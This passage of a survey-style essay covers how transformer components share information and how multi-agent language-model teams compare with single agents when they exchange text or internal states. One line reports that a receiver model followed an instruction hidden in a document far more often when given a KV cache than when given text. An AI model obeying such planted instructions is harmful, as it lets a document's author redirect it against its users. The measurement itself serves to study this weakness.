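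Telling more than two items apart takes more dimensions. In another test, the model read a shopping list and then a second, shuffled list with one item missing, and had to supply the missing item. Merullo and colleagues varied the signals of three heads together and found that the resulting three-dimensional space was divided into regions, one for each place in the list. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten items. When the researchers set the signals to the correct region, accuracy on lists of three rose from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight it rose to about 51%, roughly the model's unaided accuracy on lists of four.

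Picking one item out of ten takes log2 10 = 3.3 bits, and three 16-bit numbers hold 48 raw bits, so this channel inside the model starts to fail at around a fifteenth of its raw bandwidth. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse on longer lists, but more slowly, so they may have a higher-capacity version of the mechanism or a different one.

### A map of all the links

Merullo and colleagues examined links between heads whose functions they already knew. Wang scored every possible link in seven models, the largest of them Pythia-6.9B, using only the weights. The score extends the composition score to neurons and to the matrices at the model's input and output. GPT-2 small has about 630 million possible links, nearly all of them between neurons.

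Interpreting a score requires knowing what it would be by chance. Wang shows that if one component's directions are rotated at random, the squared score averages exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. For GPT-2 small, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Wang then calculates how many standard deviations each pair lies from chance.

Depending on the model, 70–89% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above or below chance, averaged over queries, keys and values. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were above and 34% below for keys, while 65% were below for values. A score below chance means the two heads use directions closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. Most pairs of neurons were near chance, although GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs with an overlap of at least 0.5, where none would be expected by chance.

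Two heads can exchange information even if their score is low. Suppose each head spreads its strength evenly over 64 directions, one direction of the writer coincides exactly with one of the reader, and all the other directions are perpendicular. The squared score is 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/4,096, well below the chance level of 1/768. Wang's method would then count the pair as overlapping less than chance, although information can pass along the shared direction. This may be why the plain score missed the links through queries and values that Merullo and colleagues found. It worked better for keys, where the head known to help GPT-2's induction heads had the highest score as a writer into each of them.

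Wang also looked for clusters of heads in GPT-2 small. Only 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links between heads stood out even from other trained pairs of the same kind and distance. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks divided the connected heads into five groups of 19 to 38, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One group, with 30 heads, contained all five known induction heads.

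To test whether this group worked together, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The average loss normally falls from 12.6 on the random block to 0.2 on the copy, because the model can look up what came next the first time. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement, while freezing random groups of the same size in the same layers typically removed 1.9%. The five induction heads accounted for 60.8% and the other 25 heads for 72.9%, so each part of the group could do much of what the other did. In GPT-2 medium, freezing the five induction heads removed only 4.7%, but freezing their whole community removed 93.4%.

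The test is less convincing for some of the other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, random groups of heads did nearly as much damage as the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, so it was hardly specialized.

Wang also searched for the directions that heads use most in common, and picked the two most concerned with a token's position rather than its identity. Deleting these two directions from the stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B, removed 82–96% of the copying improvement in six models. Deleting two random directions had almost no effect. But deleting the two shared directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7, depending on the model. On a typical token, a rise of 1.3 cuts the probability of the right token to about a quarter of what it was, and a model whose loss rises by 9.7 has practically stopped working. The experiment is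 better evidence that many parts of a model depend on a few shared directions than that these directions serve copying in particular.

All of this comes from a preprint by one author. A map made from weights shows which links are possible, but not how much information flows through them on a given text.

### Wide between large parts, narrow between small ones

Whether the parts of a transformer share a wide channel depends on which parts one means. A member of an agent team is a whole model, so the fairest comparison is with a large part of a model, such as its lower or upper half. Everything the lower half contributes at a given position has to pass through the stream at the boundary between the halves. A stream of 4,096 numbers carries 65,536 raw bits per token, and perhaps a few thousand effective bits, judging by the packing experiments. Even 4,870 bits is about 300 times the most that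 a token can carry. If a vector held only ten tokens' worth of text, the usual limit for compressors that work in one go, it would still carry far more than a single token. Premise 1 of the integration argument is therefore right about parts of this size.

The links that researchers have traced in detail between individual heads and neurons use one to three directions and seem to carry a few bits per step, less than a token could. If bandwidth decided whether two parts belonged to the same agent, the two halves of a model would belong to the same agent, but many pairs of heads inside them would not.

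A defender of the premise can reply that integration depends on the whole network of links, where many narrow ones add up. GPT-2 small has 144 heads of 64 numbers each, so for every token they can together bring in 9,216 numbers from the current and earlier positions. Each head's output is also available to every later layer. This reply seems right to me as a description of how a transformer holds together, but accepting it means giving up the simple idea that wide links connect the parts of one agent and narrow links connect separate agents.

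The five clusters in Wang's map of GPT-2 small are specialized, but they are far less independent than the rooms in Simon's building. Wang reports a modularity of 0.283, which means that the share of link weight inside clusters is 28 percentage points higher than it would be if links formed regardless of cluster. That chance share is a little over 20% for clusters of these sizes, so roughly half of the link weight runs between clusters. In the example of the two rooms, only 2% of the interaction passes between rooms.

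Wang also scored models before and during training. In a randomly initialized copy of GPT-2 small, only about 4% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, as expected without any structure. In Pythia-160m, after a thousand training steps, 61% of pairs scored above chance for keys and 73% for queries. Pairs of heads that avoid each other became common later, mostly after step 1,000. The stream stayed the same width throughout training, so its width made these links possible, but training determined which components used them.

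## What is lost when agents send each other text

An agent's message to another agent usually leaves out most of what the sender has read. Information theory limits how much such a message can reveal, and researchers have recently run many tests comparing teams of agents with single agents. Most of the losses they have traced come from what the sender left out rather than from the use of text itself.

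### The data-processing inequality

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything in one agent's context, and M a message that the agent writes from C. The message can reflect the answer only through the context, and the data-processing inequality follows:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

An agent's message can't contain more information about the answer than the agent's context does, however well the agent writes it. The message may still be easier to use, as a clerk's summary of a court file may be easier to use than the file.

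Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that the best possible guesser with the whole context makes no more errors than the best possible guesser with only the message. Someone with the whole context could write the same message and apply any method of guessing the answer from it, so they would be wrong exactly as often as someone who used that method on the message alone.

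This argument assumes that one context contains everything the messages draw on. If three subagents search different parts of the web, no single context contains all the pages unless one agent reads three times as much. The argument also assumes that the reader uses its context perfectly, which language models don't do when the context is long or noisy. Tran and Kiela allow for this by distinguishing the full context from the degraded version that a model effectively uses. A message can be more informative than the degraded version, though not the full context, so a good summary may help a model that would have used the original poorly.

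They tested the idea with questions that require several facts in sequence, taken from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. A single agent and five kinds of team had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes for itself before it answers. In the sequential team, the closest to a single agent, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in order and pass on their results, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer separately and criticize each other before an aggregator decides. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over both collections and four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

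| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. At every higher cap, Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. Some teams scored higher in particular cases. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate reached 47.0% on MuSiQue and the single agent reached 41.9%.

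Equal caps matter because a team normally does more computation than a single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies and examined 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single agent that answered once. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and take a vote.

The data-processing inequality doesn't explain all of these results. Both debaters work on the whole question, so they have the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents have the same evidence, no exchange of messages can add information about the answer. Any difference between debate and a single agent must then come from how well the models use their computation.

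Lost text also explains only part of the sequential team's deficit. Tran and Kiela examined 1,175 attempts at MuSiQue questions by Gemini 2.5 Flash with a cap of 1,000 tokens. Only the single agent was right in 124 of them, and only the team was right in 72. In 23 of the 124, the team wrote the correct answer somewhere in its reasoning but lost it before the end. In the other 101 it never wrote the correct answer, and Tran and Kiela describe workers who drifted from the question and followed up nearly twice as many names as the single agent did. Some of that drift may have started with a relay that left out part of the question, but the counts don't show how often.

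They also deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue. When they masked tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead at 30%, but the sequential team overtook it at 70%. When they deleted tokens, the single agent still had a small lead at 70%, and when they added irrelevant sentences, it led throughout. In this test, a team could therefore compensate for some kinds of heavy corruption, but not all.

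### When a shorter message helps

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* that for any single agent there is a team that produces the same output, provided the team's relay messages can be as long as necessary. They divide the single agent's run into three parts and assign each to a different worker with the same model and policies. Each worker passes its complete context to the next, which therefore starts with exactly what the single agent had at that point and continues in the same way.

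Yu and colleagues call this an equivalence, but the proof shows only that a team can copy any single agent, not that a single agent can copy any team. A team can combine different models or keep confusing material out of a worker's context, which an agent that accumulates everything in one context can't do.

For relays of limited length, they weigh what the message leaves out against what the next worker needs. Let M be one worker's context, m its relay message, Y what the next worker has to work out, and X the next worker's own instructions. The score of a relay is the amount of context it repeats, minus β times the amount it reveals about Y, and a lower score is better:

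score = I(M; m) − β · I(m; Y | X)

The weight β sets how much one bit of useful information is worth against one bit of clutter. A single agent carries its whole context forward, which amounts to a relay with m = M and a score of H(M) − β · I(M; Y | X). Subtracting the score of a shorter relay from this gives the gain from using the relay:

G = H(M | m) − β · Δ, where Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

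H(M | m) is the information the relay drops, and Δ is the part of it that the next worker needed. Suppose a worker's context consists of 10 independent random bits. The next worker needs the first two, and its instructions reveal nothing about them.

| Relay | Bits dropped | Needed bits dropped (Δ) | Gain G | Best chance that the next worker is right |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The whole context (10 bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
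| Both needed bits and one other (3 bits) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| One needed bit and two others (3 bits) | 7 | 1 | 7 − β | 50% |
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2β | 25% |

Two of these relays send three bits each, but one works perfectly and the other leaves the next worker to guess, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how much a relay hurts performance.

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. If β is 3, sending nothing has a gain of 4, which is better than passing on the whole context, even though a worker who receives nothing would be right only a quarter of the time. The gain is in units of the score, and it follows accuracy only if β has a suitable value. Yu and colleagues interpret β as the ability of the next model, because a long context confuses a weak model but a strong one can use it. They acknowledge that they didn't measure β, and that they judged how hard each task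 is to summarize from its structure.

They then compared teams with single agents in 18 cases, using three models on each of six measures. In the main comparison, the single agent went through the same subtasks in the same order as the team but kept everything in one context. The first number in the table is the team's lead over that agent in percentage points. The number in brackets, calculated from the same results, is the team's lead over an ordinary single agent that organized the work itself.

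| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | +19.4 (0.0) | +15.7 (−1.5) | +2.3 (−6.0) |
| Collecting facts from the web (WideSearch) | +7.9 (+11.4) | +6.3 (+14.1) | +2.8 (+2.6) |
| Trip plans, common-sense checks (TravelPlanner) | +1.1 (+1.1) | +18.3 (+10.0) | +2.8 (+4.4) |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | +8.0 (+5.0) | +8.6 (−5.0) | −0.3 (+0.3) |
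| Office tasks (WorkBench) | −0.5 (−3.4) | −8.6 (−6.2) | −1.4 (−3.4) |
| Trip plans, firm constraints (TravelPlanner) | +1.7 (+1.7) | +16.1 (+11.6) | −23.3 (−17.7) |

The team led in 13 cases and trailed in five. Its advantage was usually smallest with the strongest model, as Yu and colleagues had predicted. The comparison overstates the team's advantage, because the single agent often did worse when it had to follow the team's subtasks. Against the ordinary single agent, the team led in ten cases, trailed in seven and tied in one. The household figures come from prompts with worked examples. Without them, the team with the weakest model beat the ordinary single agent by 18 points. Several differences are too small to mean anything, such as the 0.5 points on office tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, which is one task out of 210.

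Two of the failures show what can get lost when agents relay information. In one, a traveler wanted a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson for at most $1,400. The team's instructions to its transport, lodging, meal and sightseeing specialists left out the budget. With Qwen3.5-27B, the team produced a $1,599 plan, while the single agent, which had the $1,400 limit in its context, stayed within budget.

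In the other example, a user wanted a task on a project board with a deadline of "next Friday". The day was Thursday, November 30, 2023, and the correct date was December 8. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent that read the records chose December 1. The relay form had a field for the date but none for the user's phrase or the current day, so the agent that created the task couldn't notice the mistake. With GPT-4o-mini, the reading agent worked out the right date, but it misread an error message about its permissions and reported that no action was necessary.

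In both cases, a few more tokens would have been enough, but the designers of the relays had left no place for the item that turned out to matter. Yu and colleagues also deliberately removed useful details. When they left out the locations and states of objects, the household team's success fell by 1.5 points with each of the two weaker models and by 5.2 points with the strongest. The drop is surprisingly small, possibly because the second worker could still find some objects by looking for them.

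### What a full transcript preserves

The proof that a team can copy a single agent works because a transformer's internal states depend only on its weights and the tokens it has read. A copy with the same weights that reads the full transcript in the same order can therefore recompute the original's residual streams and KV cache, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

Suppose a model sends a 1,000-token transcript to a copy of itself, and the model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each. The residual streams for the whole transcript take up about 2.1 billion bits, while the transcript itself holds at most 15,600. But the copy has the same weights, so it can compute all of those vectors from the transcript. By the data-processing inequality, the vectors contain no information about the answer that the copy couldn't get from the text. The copy can even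 recover the probabilities of the tokens that the model considered but didn't choose at each step, by reading the text up to that point. Sending the vectors would save the copy the computation needed to process the text.

Premise 2 of the integration argument holds that team members have only a narrow channel between them. This fairly describes what copies of one model usually send each other, but a text message can be as long as the context window allows. Two copies differ in the text that only one of them has read.

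This holds only if the two copies read the same tokens from the beginning, because the state at each position depends on everything before it. A subagent normally starts with its own instructions, so the same transcript produces different vectors in it. The subagent then has all the information in the transcript but may interpret it differently, as two people can with the same file.

The transcript also has to be complete for a copy of the model to recompute its states. If a system strips out the model's private reasoning before passing on the result, a copy can't recompute the states that depended on that reasoning. Researchers have built models that do some of their reasoning by feeding vectors back into themselves instead of writing tokens, and if these steps involve any randomness, a copy can't repeat them from the transcript.

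An agent can recompute another agent's internal states from its transcript only if both run the same model. A subagent that runs on a different model from the lead, as in Anthropic's research system, would compute different states from the same transcript. Even when the agents run the same model, their contexts diverge once each samples its own next token or gets its own search results. To keep their contexts identical, each agent would have to read everything the others read, and engineers divide the work among subagents partly to avoid that.

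### When each agent has part of the facts

Relay messages matter most when the agents start with different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a minimal example in which three agents each see one coin toss and must determine whether the number of heads is odd. One or two tosses reveal nothing about the answer, but all three settle it. Three bits of communication are therefore enough, but leaving out any one of them is as bad as sending nothing.

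Psychologists have long used a similar design, called a hidden profile, to study human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts it for language models. In one of its tasks, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency, and the options include two towns and a hill. All four know the same seven facts, which make the hill look like a bad choice because a mudslide blocks the trails to it. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to the first town, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and a large fire is blocking the truck. Only someone who combines these facts can see that the hill is the right choice. The agents don't know that their information differs.

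Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks in which the facts were divided among a group of agents. Groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents given all the facts answered correctly 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues selected most of the tasks so that an agent with partial information would usually fail, and designed the shared facts to point to a wrong answer, so ordinary teamwork is probably less likely to mislead agents.

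Longer discussions didn't fix the problem. On three of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 10.8% of the time after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Telling the agents to share all their information raised accuracy to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for a single agent with all the facts. Having one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

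The clearest result comes from a test on 18 tasks, in which Li and colleagues automatically added everything an agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. Both conditions used text and the same number of the same agents, and differed in whether the facts got into the text. A less forceful method helped GPT-4.1 groups almost as much, raising accuracy to 80.0%. It required each agent, before anyone voted, to state one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

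Human groups have the same difficulty. On the three tasks that people also tried, human groups were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, while people with all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. Groups of people and groups of language models both seem prone to discussing what everyone already knows, so the cause can't be anything specific to tokens.

### Teams on longer tasks

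Hidden profiles are short puzzles. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on longer tasks that involve tools, such as web searches and programming. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, with nine models and six benchmarks. In the four team designs, the members worked alone and had their results combined, reported to an orchestrator, discussed the task as equals, or both reported to an orchestrator and talked with each other. All designs had the same limit on total steps.

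On average, the teams scored 0.3% below the single agent, but results varied widely between benchmarks. On a financial analysis benchmark, the single agent was right 34.9% of the time and the team with an orchestrator 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One member could study the regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations, and none of them needed the others' findings to start. On a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the team whose members worked alone 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. To build a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the grid and crafts the wall. The team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different members, and two of the three jobs were unnecessary.

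Averaged over all benchmarks, the teams that communicated scored about the same as the single agent. The single agent scored 46.6%, the team of equals that discussed the task 47.7%, the team with an orchestrator 46.3% and the combined design 45.2%. The team whose members worked without communicating scored 37.0%. The combined design used about six times as many turns as the single agent but scored slightly lower.

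Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict performance from features of the task and the team, and it explained about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. They consider their most robust finding to be that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. But the term that tests whether extra agents help less when a single agent does well didn't survive their strictest check. The term that did survive shows only that scores tend to be high in general where a single agent does well. The 45% threshold did fit almost all of the 16 pairs of models and benchmarks in the two programming sets, but each of these results rests on only 20 tasks.

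One explanation for the drawbacks of teamwork is that agents must compress a global context into messages. Agents that share internal states directly might avoid this. If the agents are copies of one model, such sharing would mainly save time and money, because a full transcript contains the same information as the internal states.

### What a gap in performance shows about the number of agents

None of these studies was designed to count agents. Kim and colleagues define a single agent as a system with one "reasoning locus", a loop that one model instance controls, and they fix the count before running any test. Still, the integration argument implies that a narrow channel keeps a team from being one agent, and a loss of performance can look like a sign of this.

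The size of the gap doesn't reliably indicate the number of agents. The same team designs with the same models gained a lot in finance and lost a lot in Minecraft, and it would be odd to conclude that a team was one agent in finance and several in Minecraft. Performance also varies when the number of agents stays the same. With Qwen3.5-27B, Yu and colleagues' single agent solved 90.3% of the household tasks when it organized the work itself and 70.9% when they gave it the team's list of subtasks.

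The number of agents can also depend on the definition when there is no gap between the group and a single agent. In the proof by Yu and colleagues, three workers who pass on their complete contexts behave just like one agent. An engineer who counts loops gets three. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts threads, where a thread is a sequence of model calls that read only the task and the sequence's own earlier outputs. The three workers form one thread by that definition, and the system's behavior doesn't favor either count.

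At least in tests such as the hidden profile, a gap measures how much of the members' knowledge reaches the decision. This matters for agency because an agent acts on what it takes to be true, and a group whose members never mention their separate facts doesn't act on a single view of the situation. The same group comes much closer to doing so when its members have to disclose everything and it gets the answer right. But individuals also often fail to use what they know. In nine of the 72 cases that only the sequential team got right, Tran and Kiela's single agent wrote the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one. That slip is no reason to count it as two agents.

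The tests also leave out goals, because the members of these teams all had the same task. Suppose two copies of one model read the same complete case file, and one is told to prosecute the accused while the other is told to defend them. Both have the same evidence, so a test of relay loss would detect no loss. They are still two agents, because they are trying to bring about opposite verdicts.

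## Agents that exchange internal states

Two running models can communicate without text if software with access to both copies internal vectors from one into the other. Researchers call this latent communication. The agents remain separate runs with their own instructions, so these systems are a good way to test how much of the difference between a team and a single model comes from communicating through text.

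### Shared code without shared state

A model can use another model's vectors only if the two share a code, meaning that a given internal vector represents the same thing in both. Copies of one model share a code because their weights are identical. If a direction in the residual stream represents Greece in one copy, it represents Greece in the other. But the copies don't share a state, which would mean reading and writing the same current activations. Each copy computes its own stream from its own context.

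| | Shared code | Shared state |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Two layers of one running model** | Yes | Yes |
| **Copies of a model that exchange text** | Yes | No |
| **Copies that hand over a cache** | Yes | The receiver gets a copy of the sender's state at one moment |
| **Different models with a trained converter** | Only through the converter | The receiver gets a converted copy |
| **Different models that exchange text** | Not in general | No |

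After a cache has changed hands, the sender's later states don't reach the receiver, so the two have less in common than two layers do. (Some systems let several workers write to one cache at the same time.)

Copies of a model with shared representations can benefit from exchanging activations only if their contexts differ. Ramesh and Li (2025) point out in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* that two copies with the same prompt compute the same activations, so inserting one's vectors into the other would change nothing.

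### Sending weighted embeddings

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, left out the step in which the software draws a single token from the model's probabilities. Their method, CIPHER, sends the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by probability:

vector = p_1 · e_1 + p_2 · e_2 + … + p_V · e_V

Here p_i is the probability of token i, e_i is its embedding and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6 and the correct digit, 6, a probability of 0.4. A text message would most likely contain only the 9, but CIPHER sends 0.6 · e_9 + 0.4 · e_6, which also includes the 6.

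These vectors take the place of a text message's embeddings in the receiver's input and then pass through all of its layers. The two models need the same vocabulary, but not the same embeddings. For messages from LLaMA-65B to LLaMA2-70B, Pham and colleagues averaged the second model's embeddings, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

Two copies of LLaMA2-70B debated for three rounds, using either text or CIPHER. On arithmetic problems, accuracy was 81.1% with text and 85.0% with CIPHER. On grade-school math it rose from 64.8% to 66.0%, a difference of two or three questions out of 200. Gains on three other tests ranged from 0.8 to 3.2 points. In another experiment, the models sent averages only at steps where they were unsure of the next token and ordinary tokens elsewhere, and kept nearly all of the benefit. When they did the opposite, accuracy fell sharply. So the useful extra information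 was in the alternative tokens that text leaves out.

### Sending hidden states

A hidden state is the vector in the residual stream after a particular layer. In Ramesh and Li's method, the sender and receiver each process their own prompt up to layer 26. The software then replaces the vector at the receiver's last token with the one at the sender's last token, and the receiver continues through its remaining layers and writes an answer. The sender stops at layer 26 and generates no text, which saves most of its computation.

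In one test, the sender read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver had to say which country Alice was in. In another, the sender read news about three companies and the receiver had to choose one to invest in. Both agents were copies of the same model.

| | No communication | Text message | Sender's vector | One agent with both prompts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
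| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
| Countries, Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Investments, Llama-3.2-3B | 38.6% | 74.3% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Investments, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 85.7% | 95.7% | 100% |

Sending the vector closed most of the performance gap between agents that don't communicate and a single agent with all the information. Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 by trying every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on these same two games, so the results probably overstate the method's performance slightly.

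Text likely did worse because the sender of a text message has to decide what to mention without knowing the question. Ramesh and Li cite evidence that, by the middle layers, a model's vector for a name already includes facts about the thing it names, so the vector for the Acropolis may include Greece whether or not anyone asks about countries. Capacity can't explain the difference, because a single well-chosen word would have been enough in either game. Picking one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, and picking one of three companies takes 1.6.

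The method did less well when both agents had to reason about the same question. With Llama-3.2-3B as the sender and Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, it beat a text debate on five of seven tests and tied on one. It lost on grade-school math, scoring 64% compared with 75% for the debate and 60% for the receiver alone. One vector probably can't replace several written steps of a calculation.

Other methods send a longer series of vectors. Interlat, a system from *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), takes the vectors from the sender's last layer and inserts them into the receiver's input between two marker tokens. A small trained network first rescales them, because the receiver's input normally consists of word embeddings.

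### Sending the cache

The largest of the three payloads is the KV cache, which covers every layer and every token the sender has processed. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the transfer. The sender fills its cache by processing its prompt and writing its output, and the receiver builds a short cache by processing its own instructions. The software then appends the sender's entries to the receiver's, layer by layer. It also has to renumber them, because most current models encode a token's position in its key. If the receiver's instructions take up 200 positions, the sender's first entry becomes number 201. The receiver then generates text as if it had processed the sender's text itself.

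Jin and colleagues assume that a cache and the corresponding text lead to roughly the same output when both agents run the same model. If so, the receiver should do no better with a cache than with the complete text, but in their tests it did. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 61.3% of 351 questions about long documents with a cache and 51.6% with text. When the researchers hid an extra instruction in the middle of the document, the receiver followed it in 73.3% of cases with a cache and 15.6% with text.

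One possible reason is that the receiver's own instructions change the states it computes from the same text. If so, a cache passes on the sender's interpretation of a document as well as its content. The result could also depend on how the experimenters presented the text.

LatentMAS, from *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), applies the idea to a chain of four agents that run the same model: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge. The first three agents reason by feeding their last-layer vector back in as the next input, and each then passes its whole cache, including what it inherited, to the next agent. Only the judge writes text. Every agent also receives the question as text, and the judge's prompt includes a warning that the latent information may be irrelevant.

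The system's developers report better accuracy and speed than strong single-model and text-based systems, but later comparisons by other researchers are less favorable. The figures below for Qwen3-8B come from *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which promotes a rival method, KITE, that sends one layer of the cache. Numbers in brackets are seconds per question.

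| Test | Text team | LatentMAS (whole cache) | KITE (one layer) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 95.1% (27) | 93.7% (7) | 94.2% (7) |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 89.6% (111) | 80.5% (63) | 88.4% (57) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.0% (246) | 46.4% (88) | 49.4% (115) |
| Contest math (AIME 2024) | 76.6% (542) | 46.6% (423) | 63.3% (601) |

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on seven benchmarks. The text team beat LatentMAS in 18 of the 21 combinations, tied in two and lost in one. The cache was usually much faster, but timings of such systems can leave out the time spent moving data. Liu notes that a transfer saves time only if the computation it avoids would take longer than moving and inserting the data. On GPQA, the caches came to about 262 million numbers per question, or 4.2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Sending that much data would take about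 four seconds at one gigabit per second and 42 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

It is also important to compare text and latent teams with a single agent, because both may be solving a problem that one agent doesn't have. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Smieszek and Ge, 2026) reports this comparison for Qwen3.5 models on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. Agents in the latent team had to pass on both a cache and the fixed-size states that these models keep in many of their layers. On average, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 91.2% alone, 90.5% as a text team and 90.5% as a latent team. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.8%, 85.0% and 86.7%. The latent team needed less than half as many output tokens as the text team, but the single agent was usually the fastest.

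### Sending much less

Several experiments from 2026 drastically narrowed the channel between agents, and accuracy often stayed about the same or improved. This suggests that the width of the channel did not make the difference.

Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, compressed the caches that LatentMAS agents pass along. They kept the entries for the agents' reasoning but only about 100 positions from their prompts, or 10–20% of the prompt cache, choosing those to which the sender's reasoning had given the most attention. They then added a small correction to the remaining values to make up for the part of the deleted values that couldn't be reconstructed from them. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 65.4% with full caches, 65.2% with compressed ones, and 62.5% when the agents sent almost none of the prompt cache. The loss is small probably because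 every agent reads the question in text, so much of the prompt cache repeats what the receiver already has.

Compression did lower scores on tests of knowledge. The score on GPQA fell from 39.3% to 34.0%, while the score on programming tasks rose from 58.2% to 59.7%. Li, An and Du suggest that facts in a prompt serve as evidence, while in programming the extra context may mostly distract. When Liao and colleagues removed only about a tenth of the cache positions, the score on another programming test fell by six points, although the test had 100 questions, so a drop of that size could be chance.

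KITE goes further and sends one layer of the cache out of 28 or 36. To choose the layer, Zhang and colleagues ran the last agent once with the full cache and recorded its last-layer vectors. They then ran it again with the cache of one layer at a time, making it follow the same tokens, and measured how far the vectors moved:

distortion of layer l = average of (vector with the full cache − vector with layer l only)²

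They chose the layer with the smallest distortion on 350 medical and math questions, and used it for every other task. Using only that layer scored higher than using the full cache in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, and adding more layers generally lowered accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues think that using only one layer of the cache filters out redundant or conflicting information. On programming tasks, the last agent gave its top choice of token a probability of around 90% with one layer, compared with less than 50% with all the layers. Another explanation is that the caches mostly hurt performance, and a smaller one did less harm. Their main comparison doesn't include an agent working alone, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. But the chosen layer did better than a random one, which suggests that the content mattered to some extent.

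These results suggest that raw bandwidth is a poor measure of how well two agents are connected. On GPQA with Qwen3-8B, the full caches held 4.2 billion bits, the single layer held 115 million, and the text team's messages held at most 113,000 (about 6,250 tokens). Accuracy rose as the number of bits fell, from 46.4% with the full cache to 49.4% with one layer and 57.0% with text.

Effective bandwidth, the bits that change what the receiver does, is a better measure but still imperfect, because it includes changes for the worse. The full cache had a large, mostly bad effect on the last agent. Liu similarly argues, more generally, that a richer representation isn't necessarily more useful, because the receiver may not be able to use it.

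### Connecting different models

Most of these methods depend on both agents running the same model. Two models can differ in the width of their vectors, their number of layers and the way they split text into tokens. Even when all of these match, they may still encode information differently. Liu lists twelve methods that assume a common model, although two of them, CIPHER and Ramesh and Li's method, also worked with different models.

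The usual solution is a trained converter. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a general formula:

z = f(h), and the receiver answers from the question together with z

Here h stands for the sender's internal vectors, f is the converter and z is what the receiver gets. Both models stay frozen, and training adjusts only f. Cache-to-Cache (2025) trains a network that converts one model's cache and merges it into another's, and reports higher accuracy than with text messages.

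Ramesh and Li's converter is a single matrix W. They ran 3,072 ordinary sentences through both models, collected the two vectors for the last token of each sentence, and chose W to make

average of ‖z − W · y‖²

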